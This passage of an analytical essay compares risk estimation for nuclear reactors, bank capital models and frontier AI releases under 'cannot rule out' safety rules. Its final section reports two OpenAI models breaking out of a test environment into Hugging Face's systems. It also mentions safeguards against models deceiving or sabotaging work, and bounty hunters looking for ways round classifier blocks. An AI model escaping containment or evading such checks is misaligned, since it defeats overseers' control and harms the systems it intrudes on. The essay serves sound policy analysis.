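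Something very similar had already happened on 22 March 1975, when a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled several safety systems that the designers had meant to be independent. The plant had broken the rules on keeping cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and their only source of replacement water was a small pump intended for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

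Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear matters, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group that included past critics and defenders of the study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired the group.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a "conscientious and honest effort". They thought event trees and fault trees were sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated its uncertainty. They wrote that a factor of 5 was too small, though they did not have time to work out a better one.

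One reason they gave was that some failure rates were based on only a few data points. Another was that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range, although reactors differ. In 1975, for example, many lacked an automatic pump shut-off that cut the chance of one type of core melt by a factor of ten. Lewis and colleagues also rejected the square-root method. They wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind" and that the NRC's staff should have stopped defending it long before.

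The team's analysis of the Browns Ferry fire had a different flaw. The last four relief valves stopped working because the shared tank supplying their compressed air was empty, but the team treated the failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that it would have happened sooner than it did. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that had just done 250 miles on a full tank would have a 15% chance of doing 500 on the next one.

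One member, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, went further than the others. He doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a melt was well below the limit set by experience. Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 could have been an excellent best estimate without justifying a bound of 1 in 4,000.

The nuclear industry's side also thought the error bars were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compared the Lewis review with earlier ones from the Electric Power Research Institute, which the power companies fund. It concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. Applying both corrections to the core-melt figure in the simplest way lowers the best estimate to 1 in 240,000 but raises the error factor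 from 5 to 65. The upper end of the range is then about 1 in 3,700, close to Rasmussen's 1 in 4,000, even though the best estimate is 12 times lower.

### The withdrawal of January 1979

The NRC accepted the review group's findings. In its statement of 18 January 1979, which Hendrie sent to Congress, it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. On 28 March, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

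The NRC kept the method but told its staff to limit their use of the study. They could use it to compare designs or rank accident paths, but not as the main basis for any regulatory decision. When they compared nuclear power with other dangers, they had to mention the wide uncertainty and the difficulty of trusting estimates far below what experience could confirm. The NRC would also include the Lewis review whenever someone asked for the study's summary.

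### Honest overconfidence or strategic precision

The evidence on the calculations mostly suggests that Rasmussen's team was overconfident rather than dishonest. A team that wanted a low answer would have made its mistakes in that direction, but this team also made choices that raised the estimated risk. It gave operators little credit for rescuing a failing plant, as they had at Browns Ferry, and it "smoothed" its results in a way that Lewis and colleagues called plain wrong. Both choices made the estimate higher. In a review of the 1974 draft that the NRC has since released, the regulatory staff thought its accident probabilities were generally too high. Lewis told The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he thought Rasmussen agreed that the uncertainty was greatly understated.

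The executive summary is harder to excuse. Lewis and colleagues found it a poor description of the study, written for the public "in a generally soothing tone". Reviewers of the draft had often asked for the graphs to say "early fatalities", but the staff never made this small change. The staff also failed to mark correctly where the curves for other disasters passed from recorded events to extrapolation, though several reviewers had asked for this. In reply to a worry about groundwater, the study said that strontium from a melted core would reach a small river at well below the permitted concentration. The review group used the study's own numbers and found that it would exceed the limit tenfold.

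The NRC then announced the study in October 1975 with a press release that repeated the 1 in 5 billion figure and called the work "soundly based and impressive". This was false precision, and the industry the NRC regulated stood to gain from it. That does not prove officials knew the range was too narrow, and these documents contain nothing like the tobacco memos. Lewis and colleagues thought part of the staff had developed a "siege mentality" after years of reasonable and unreasonable attacks. This seems a likely explanation, since people who feel besieged can reject a fair correction without doubting their own numbers.

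### The opposite complaint about low doses

Supporters of nuclear power have long accused its opponents, and the regulators, of exaggerating too. They object to the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, down to zero. If a dose of 100 units gives cancer to one person in a hundred, the model predicts that a dose of one unit will give it to one in ten thousand, or 1,000 people in a population of ten million. But if there is a safe level above one unit, that dose would cause no cancers.

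The best human data in the 1970s came from much larger doses, including those at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so scientists had to extrapolate to lower ones. In 1972, a National Academy of Sciences committee used a single cancer rate per unit of dose, but warned that this might well overestimate the risk from doses received slowly. Rasmussen's medical advisers recommended cutting the expected number of most cancers by as much as a factor of five for low doses received slowly. They made an exception for breast cancer, where the human data showed no such reduction.

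Lewis and colleagues found that most radiation biologists favoured some reduction for low doses but disagreed about its size. Some thought there should be none, and a very few thought that low doses did more harm per unit than high ones. The group concluded that the true number of delayed cancers could be about five times the study's figure, and was certainly no more than ten times that figure. Such an error would have made reactors look safer than they were, the opposite of what the industry complained about.

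Better data would not easily settle the matter. The severe accident would cause 170 extra cancers a year among people who would have 17,000 a year anyway. Even if the estimate were not reduced for doses received slowly, the increase would be at most about 5%, and doctors could not tell which patients the accident had harmed.

The dispute continued. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued that the straight line overstates the risk of small doses. In 2006 another National Academies committee supported the straight line. In 2023 a study of more than 300,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with dose, including at fairly low doses. This is evidence against a high threshold, but it doesn't rule out a threshold at the very small doses a distant town might receive.

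American policy has moved away from the straight-line model. In May 2025 President Trump declared in an executive order that the model lacked a sound scientific basis. He told the NRC to reconsider it, along with the rule that plants must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", and to finish the new regulations by November 2026. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended his department's use of that rule. The evidence against the model is less conclusive than the order implies.

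Regulators can reasonably use the model because, as Lewis and colleagues noted, committees setting safety limits properly lean towards caution when they do not know the answer. A dose limit chosen this way is a decision about how much to protect people. The same caution becomes exaggerated doubt when a campaigner multiplies a tiny dose by the population of a whole continent and presents the result as a death toll.

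### What later experience showed

The NRC now uses these probabilities alongside engineering judgement, an approach it calls "risk-informed" regulation. Plants still need spare capacity and several separate layers of protection, whatever the calculated risk. This follows the advice of the review group, which wanted plants to defend against fires and earthquakes themselves because nobody could list every way these might make two systems fail together. The NRC also took more care over outside criticism when it updated Rasmussen's work. It says it appointed a special committee of American and foreign experts in June 1989 to review the new study.

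Comparing such estimates with events is a crude form of backtesting, and the study's own attempt was not very informative. Its staff defended fault trees with 50 cases in which the observed failure rate was within a factor of 4 of the prediction. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that these successes were simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose predicted failure rate was determined by that of one known part. As a harder test, they cited a case in which inspectors in Germany had found the emergency shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of order. One such failure in 659 reactor-years suggested a rate four to five times Rasmussen's estimate, though a single event is weak evidence.

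Three Mile Island tested the core-melt figure. If the true rate was 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one melt in those 659 reactor-years was about 3%. At the upper end of the stated range, the chance was about 15%. The accident therefore counts against the central estimate but does not refute the study. The study did rather well in other ways, having identified small leaks, routine disturbances and human error as important sources of risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these enough attention. At Three Mile Island, a routine disturbance led to a small leak through a stuck valve. The review group had guessed that the study underrated what operators could do to save a reactor, but here the operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling.

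By the time of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect 0.7 core melts in that time. There were three such accidents at large power plants (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), and the chance of three or more would have been about 3%. The observed rate is about 1 in 4,700, just inside Rasmussen's factor of 5. But he studied only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl was a very different Soviet design. Excluding it leaves two accidents, and the chance of two or more would have been about 16%, which is not very surprising. Counting each of the three reactors that melted at Fukushima would instead raise the total from three to five and the rate to 1 in 2,800, outside the range. Those three meltdowns were hardly independent, though, since one tsunami had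 disabled the cooling of all three reactors.

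## Banks that calculate their own risk

Nuclear regulators had to wait decades for enough accidents to test Rasmussen's figure. Banks' forecasts are much easier to check, because outsiders can compare a loan forecast with defaults within a year and a trading forecast with losses by the next evening. Regulators have let large banks use their own risk models for trading since the 1990s and for loans since 2007, and a bank saves money by reporting a lower risk. Researchers can therefore measure how far the reported risks fell short of actual losses, and whether the shortfall grew when a bank had more to gain.

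### Capital and risk weights

Suppose a bank lends out €100 million, of which €92 million came from depositors and €8 million from shareholders. The shareholders' part is the bank's *capital*. If borrowers fail to repay €5 million, the shareholders bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay €10 million, the shareholders lose all €8 million and somebody else, often the taxpayer, has to cover the other €2 million. Governments therefore require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital. Banks usually want to hold less, partly because depositors who expect a rescue will accept low interest even from a risky bank.

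The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, writes the international standards, which countries then put into law. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few categories and gave each a *risk weight*. The required capital was

8% × risk weight × size of loan

An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a loan of €1 million needed €80,000 of capital. The weight was the same for a solid exporter and a struggling restaurant chain. A bank could therefore lend to the riskier borrower and earn more interest without needing more capital.

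The second agreement, Basel II, was meant to correct this. It let banks with approved models estimate each borrower's probability of defaulting within a year, and a formula turned the estimate into a risk weight. At a default probability of 0.38%, the weight is about 65%, so the bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 it lends without collateral. At 0.54%, it needs €6.09. The weight rises most steeply for the safest borrowers, so slightly lowering a very low estimate saves a lot of capital.

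### German banks' default estimates

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied what happened next using the German central bank's register of large loans. Of 1,603 German banks, 45 applied to use their own models, and these 45 made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time over several years. During the changeover, a bank's capital requirement depended on its own estimates for some loans but not for others, but it reported default estimates for both.

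This allowed a fairly clean comparison. Suppose a machine-tool company borrows from two banks. Both estimate the probability that the company will default within a year, which doesn't depend on the terms of either loan, but only one bank's estimate determines its required capital. Between 2008 and 2012, the estimates that determined capital were 22–29% lower than the others for the same company in the same year. For a typical borrower, correcting this difference would raise required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

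The low estimates were also wrong. Loans under the banks' own models had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. The gap appeared in every year of the study, during the recession and the recovery. It was proportionately largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest:

| Reported default probability | Actual defaults divided by reported probability | Capital per €100 lent, as reported | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
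|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Behn and colleagues estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital if they had used actual default rates, 76% more than they held against the unsecured part of these loans. About €24 billion of that comes from the first row.

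The interest rates are the best evidence that banks knew these loans were not safer. We would expect banks to charge less for loans they believed were safer, but they charged more, even to the same company in the same year. The average rate was 8.8%, compared with 7.9% on loans whose capital requirements did not depend on the banks' estimates. Supervisors did not see these rates. Behn and colleagues had to infer them from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital also reported lower risk estimates for the same borrower, as we would expect if they were trying to save capital.

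The low estimates could also have a more innocent explanation, the "winner's curse". Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's default probability at 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, and the truth is 0.5%. The most optimistic bank offers the best terms and wins the business, so the register records 0.3%. The recorded estimates would then be too low even if no bank deliberately lowered its own. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but it does not easily explain the higher interest rates, since the optimistic bank should win by charging less.

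When a portfolio moved to the new system, the estimates for existing borrowers did not change significantly. But the estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults in 2009 by about 0.8 percentage points more than those for loans made the year before. This may be because loan officers stopped recording unfavourable impressions that no supervisor could check, such as doubts about a company's managers. Behn and colleagues say their findings are not about outright fraud. I think the findings show that the incentive distorted the numbers, and make it likely that some people at the banks knew, but we can't tell from them whether any particular person reported a figure he or she disbelieved.

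### Fifteen banks and the same loans

Large companies often borrow from a syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked at 14,870 such loans that American regulators tracked between 2010 and 2013. Fifteen banks had to report their own default estimates, so Plosser and Santos could compare each estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter.

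Some banks gave consistently low estimates and others consistently high ones, with one averaging 25% below the median and another 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its default estimate was about 0.07 percentage points lower. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with little capital and banks with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted size of a typical loan by a third.

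Plosser and Santos found that the link between low capital and low risk estimates remained when they compared each bank with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences in banks' attitudes to risk as the explanation. The link was weaker for loans to listed companies, where public information leaves a bank less room for judgement. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that these banks set prices using information they had left out of the estimates.

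But the study did not compare the estimates with actual defaults. An estimate was low only relative to those of other banks, which may have been too pessimistic. On average, only 2.4 of the fifteen banks reported on any one loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two estimates. Some banks were also in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital, although they had reason to prefer models that would help them later.

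Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, similarly compared nine large American banks and found that their risk estimates differed widely, but only a few banks' estimates were systematically high or low. Honest lenders can disagree because they use different models or know different things about the borrower, so disagreement alone is poor evidence of gaming. The link with scarce capital is much better evidence.

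The two main loan studies also show why we should be careful about inferring motives from patterns. Behn and colleagues found the worst underreporting of risk for the safest borrowers and attributed it to the steep part of the curve, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital. Plosser and Santos found that scarce capital had a stronger effect on estimates for risky borrowers and attributed this to the flat part, where a bank has to cut its estimate further to save the same amount. The results are compatible, since one study mostly measured proportions and the other percentage points. But if both patterns count as signs of gaming, neither is a strong test of it.

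### Trading losses after capital runs low

Banks report *value-at-risk*, or VaR, for shares, bonds and currencies. A one-day VaR of $10 million at 99% confidence means that the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. Each such day is an *exception*. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter.

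Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, which gave 497 quarterly observations. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, very close to the target, but the average was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. UBS had 25 exceptions in a single quarter.

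A bank that takes bigger risks should report a bigger VaR and still have exceptions on 1% of days. So if exceptions become more frequent after a bank loses capital, riskier trading alone can't explain the increase. Begley and colleagues found that when a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation in their sample), it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, bringing the total to more than three times the usual number. They allowed for lasting differences between banks and for quarters when markets surprised everyone. They roughly estimated that such a bank was reporting a VaR about 20% too low.

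The main rival explanation is that some banks were badly prepared for the crisis, so they lost capital and their models failed at the same time. Begley and colleagues answered this using the rule that a bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny. A bank that has already had four in nine months will probably reach five anyway, so it has less to lose from a few more. Banks in this position had an average of 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer than four.

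This comparison is less convincing than it looks, because a bank with a poor model would have many exceptions before and after the line without gaming anything. The comparison is fairer among banks close to the line, where the gap was still 2.48 to 0.50, but only 24 observations in the whole sample fell just beyond it. The link with capital is stronger evidence, though it also concerns averages across banks. A statistical study can show that reported risk falls when a bank needs it to fall, but it can't distinguish deliberate understatement from optimism. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova point to one way reported risk might fall. Regulators let banks choose the simulation method and the length of the price history, and banks with little capital tended to choose less conservative methods, each of which may be defensible on its own.

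### JPMorgan's new model

In early 2012 an office of JPMorgan Chase that managed $350 billion of spare deposits bet heavily on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bet lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The press called the affair the "London Whale" because the traders worked in London and their positions were so large.

In January 2012 the office was exceeding its VaR limit. At the end of that month it switched to a new VaR model that sharply cut the reported risk and brought it back within the limit. In May, after the losses became public, the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

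The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) drew on nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded phone calls and message exchanges. It concluded that the bank's staff had manipulated risk models to downplay risk. At the start of 2012, the bank's Chief Investment Office had also been ordered to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank needs. A passage from the Senate report, reprinted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), says that the bank largely ignored breaches of its risk limits or ended them by raising the limits. Traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the risk measures as too pessimistic and proposed changes "to lower risk results".

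This is closer to the tobacco memos than anything in the three statistical studies, because it records what people wanted while they were choosing the model. The analysts had concluded that the old model overstated the risk, and they may have sincerely believed it. Part of the reduction was probably accidental. JPMorgan's own inquiry found a spreadsheet that divided by the sum of two numbers when its designer had intended to use their average, which made prices look about half as volatile as they were. Several of the London employees declined to speak to the Senate investigators, who had no power to compel people living abroad.

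The spreadsheet error suggests how false precision can arise without anyone lying. The error halved the reported risk, which gave traders who were already complaining about their limits what they had asked for. If it had doubled the reported risk, they would have looked for a mistake right away. The Senate investigators recommended that regulators look into any new model that substantially lowers reported risk, which is sensible because traders have less reason to look for errors in that direction.

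### Penalties for too many bad days

Backtesting is regulators' oldest defence against trading-loss forecasts that are too low. They count a bank's exceptions over the last 250 trading days, roughly a year. An accurate 99% model should produce about 2.5. The Basel Committee's multiplier for the modelled requirement rises with the count, from 1.50 for up to four exceptions (the green zone) to 1.70 for five and 2.00 for ten or more (the red zone). Older rules used multipliers from 3 to 4.

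Supervisors can't be very strict about five exceptions, because an accurate model can produce that many by chance. The Basel Committee calculates that a perfectly accurate model would have exactly five in 6.7% of samples, and the same arithmetic gives five or more in about 11%. A model that is wrong at twice its stated rate has a 44% chance of staying in the green zone. Under the 1996 guidelines, which Begley and colleagues quote, a bank that leaves the green zone bears the burden of proving that its model is sound.

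The penalty is weaker than it looks, because it ends the saving from understating risk but lets the bank keep what it has already gained. A bank whose true risk would give a modelled figure of 100 needs capital of 150 if it reports honestly. If it reports 80 instead, it needs only 120 at first. Assuming its daily results follow a bell curve, losses will then exceed its VaR on about 3.1% of days, or nearly eight days a year, so the multiplier eventually rises to between 1.83 and 1.88. This raises the requirement to between 146 and 150, almost exactly what an honest bank needs.

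Because the multiplier stops at 2.00, a bank that reports less than 75% of its true risk needs less capital than an honest one, even at the highest multiplier. The supervisor's power to withdraw permission to use the model should deter this. Begley and colleagues also stress that the penalty is delayed, so a bank that is short of capital today may gladly accept a higher requirement next year, when capital may be cheaper. The penalty therefore deters least when the bank is weak. In the last quarter of 2008, after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the effect of low capital on exceptions was more than three times its usual size.

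Backtesting works less well for loans. In the safest group of German loans, banks reported a default probability of 0.06%, but the true rate was 0.53%. Even at the true rate, a bank with 100 such borrowers would see no defaults in 59% of years if defaults were independent. Supervisors who checked one model at a time could easily have missed an error that was obvious across 45 banks.

### The output floor

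The Basel Committee added a cruder protection in 2017. Under the *output floor*, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard formula would give. If the standard figure is 100, a bank whose own models produce 50 has to use 72.5, while one whose models produce 80 can use 80.

Once a bank reaches the floor, it gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the model is wrong. But a bank whose honest figure is 95 can still save capital by reporting 75. The German loans had an average risk weight of 49% under the banks' own models, about 80% of the 61.6% average for loans still under the standard approach. A bank with those averages overall would not have reached the floor, even though the estimates were badly wrong. This comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans.

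The floor also brings back some of the old problem, because a bank held at 72.5% can't lower its capital requirement by moving from a risky borrower to a safe one in the same standard category. Behn and colleagues still think their evidence favours simpler rules with less discretion. They leave open whether the whole reform did more harm than good, since banks using their own models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others.

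### Charging for risks that nobody can model

A model of trading risk needs prices, but some assets rarely trade. Under the newer Basel standards, a bank can include a risk factor, such as the extra interest an obscure company pays on its bonds, in its main model only if it can find enough real prices. It needs either 24 in a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or 100 in the year. Otherwise, it must hold separate capital against a stress scenario for that factor.

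The scenario has to be at least as cautious as the main model, which the Basel Committee (2020) requires banks to calibrate to a period of stress. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it has to assume the largest possible loss, which for a €10 million holding of an obscure bond is the full €10 million.

This capital charge resembles the American worst-case rule of 1978, except that a bank has to pay for the worst case and can then carry on trading. Regulators make unquantified risk expensive rather than forbidding it. The charge also gives the bank a reason to find real prices, which the regulator wants, whereas under Basel II a loan officer could save capital by ignoring bad news.

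Banks and their trade associations objected that a bond that rarely trades isn't necessarily dangerous. That is correct, but the charge is for not knowing how risky the bond is. They also objected that a risk factor could fail the test simply because the market had a quiet month. This was fair, and in 2019 the Committee dropped a stricter test that had allowed no gap of more than a month between prices. Their third objection, that adding up separate stress losses gives too little credit for risks that offset each other, is harder to settle because estimating these offsets requires the same missing data.

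Countries have adopted these rules at different speeds, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes the result in the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented. The EU introduced the output floor at 50% in January 2025, and it rises to 55% in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. The EU has postponed the new trading rules, including the charge for unmodelled risks, until January 2027. The UK has set start dates of January 2027 for most of the package and January 2028 for the new trading models. In July 2023, American regulators proposed a version that would have stopped banks from using their own models for loans. Banks campaigned hard against it, the regulators began rewriting it, and the old rules still applied at the start of 2026. Those rules already include a strict floor for the largest banks, because a 2010 law prevents them from using their own loan models to go below the standard requirement.

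### When one failure is too many

Backtesting depends on failures that are frequent and survivable. A bank with an accurate model has two or three exceptions a year and survives each one, so the supervisor can keep counting them. A catastrophe that must never happen can't be counted this way. A short record without disaster, like the shuttle's 24 clean flights, can hardly distinguish a small risk from one many times larger. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to support a claim that the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year.

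The penalty also fails to deter a developer whose company would not survive the catastrophe, because no company would be left to face a higher requirement the next year. Regulators can raise a surviving bank's multiplier after a bad year, but Begley and colleagues found that even this deters weak banks poorly.

A regulator could instead backtest forecasts of smaller, more common failures and trust a developer with a good record on those. The banks' experience gives some reason for caution. Counting exceptions shows how often losses exceed a threshold, but not how far they can exceed it. JPMorgan's office lost $6.2 billion over several months, though its average daily VaR was $129 million even under the more cautious model. In the German loans, the estimates for the riskiest borrowers, whose defaults were common enough to check, were only about 20% below the actual default rate. For the safest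 borrowers, whose defaults were rare, the actual rate was nine times the estimate.

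## AI developers' own "cannot rule out" rules

Some AI developers have written rules for themselves under which, if their tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability, they add safeguards and then release the model. Banks follow a similar rule when they cannot model a risk: they must hold extra capital against it but can keep trading. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models this way since May 2025. Each company wrote its own rule, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant.

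### How the trigger works

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood in 2025, matched dangerous capabilities with levels of protection. A model would cross one threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had to apply stricter protections if a model reached this threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

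Suppose testers think the chance that a model has crossed the threshold is between 5% and 60%. A disqualification rule would keep the model off the market until somebody defended a low enough upper bound on the harm it could do. Under Anthropic's policy, the company could release it immediately with the stricter protections, which would make the release more expensive.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models ...* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. This comes closer to a rule that disqualifies activities whose risk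 cannot be bounded, but OpenAI can resume development by specifying these measures, without bounding the risk.

Google has an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks, set to be reached before the real one. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this early threshold. Google thought a revision might reach the real threshold within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

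### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the weapons threshold. It reported in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some tasks related to such weapons, including acquiring viruses. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model said its behavior was different in kind from anything they had tested. None of this proved that the model could help a beginner build a weapon, and Anthropic was still investigating when it released the model.

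The stricter protections included separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material, at first only material on biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the blocks. It protected the model from theft with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. Because the model is a very large file, this limit gives the company more time to notice a theft.

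Anthropic described the extra computing the protections required as "moderate" and admitted that the blocks would sometimes stop legitimate work. After its previous release, it had decided to prepare the protections for its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need them. Admitting doubt therefore disrupted the company fairly little by then. If the protections had been a year from completion, the same test results would have put staff under much more pressure to find that the model was safely below the risk threshold.

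### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. For biology, the High level means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this.

The evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gave the agent ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. On two other tests the agent did worse than o3, but it had apparently started answering after a few seconds instead of doing long searches, so those results may understate its ability.

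OpenAI also invited seven experts to use a version of the agent without the usual refusals for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could have wasted months of a semi-experienced person's work.

OpenAI mainly argued that earlier models had already been close to the High level, so several small improvements could together carry a model across it even if each looked unimportant. This is a sensible precaution, because a company that compares each model only with the last one may never notice when one crosses the level. According to Fortune (2025), an OpenAI researcher said that releasing the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

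The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. An outside analysis, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, noted that OpenAI's claim of safety depended for the first time on these measures rather than on the model's lack of ability. A developer that cannot rule out the capability therefore still has to show that its safeguards work, and it can be overconfident about those too.

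NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. The same doubt led OpenAI to give GPT-5 the same precautionary rating, and it was still treating new models as High in biology in February 2026. Under a disqualification rule, this lasting doubt would have kept all of these models off the market.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives the most detailed account of how a company reaches "cannot rule out". OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding serious flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each skill and set a "canary threshold" on each.

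Passing all three tests is necessary for the High level but not sufficient. A model that fails one lacks a skill it would need, so OpenAI can rule out High. A model that passes all three might have the dangerous capability, or might just be good at tests, which use simplified networks without active defenders. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three. The security company Irregular ran its own tests as well:

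| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (professional hacking puzzles) | About the same | About the same |
| Consistency (attacking web applications) | 87% | 90% |
| Complete attacks on simulated networks | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular: network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and using flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: planning long attacks in stages | Not given | 0% |

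OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because the model was not consistent enough. The consistency test gave a model three attempts at each of 34 challenges, or 102 attempts, so the rise from 87% to 90% amounts to about three more successes, which could easily be chance. The improvement on simulated networks, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, is better evidence of a real change. Irregular's results were less alarming, particularly the failure to solve any of the long, staged attacks, but mixed results cannot rule out a capability. OpenAI itself applied a standard of evidence as low as any opponent of the release could have asked for.

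The rating was not very disruptive. OpenAI sent suspicious requests to an older, less capable model. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company expected this to affect very little traffic. Ordinary users kept access by default, and people who often did high-risk security work had to prove their identity.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over a more burdensome consequence of a High rating in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the rating also required protections against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that these protections applied only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" this ability, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure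 it.

OpenAI thus used opposite standards of proof for two capabilities of the same model. It added cybersecurity safeguards because it could not rule out the danger, but left out autonomy safeguards because tests had not shown the danger, even though its system card described the simulated attacks as a sign of improved "long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI's reading of the framework may have been sincere, but it required less evidence to add the safeguards that were ready than those that apparently were not.

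### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not say whether they had. The definition is open to interpretation. One way for a model to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. The founder of the Midas Project thought the attack met the definition on a plain reading, but he conceded that the model might also have to show that it could take over a computer's operating system.

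On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the previous night, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring the model wherever it could use tools. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of its cyber abilities.

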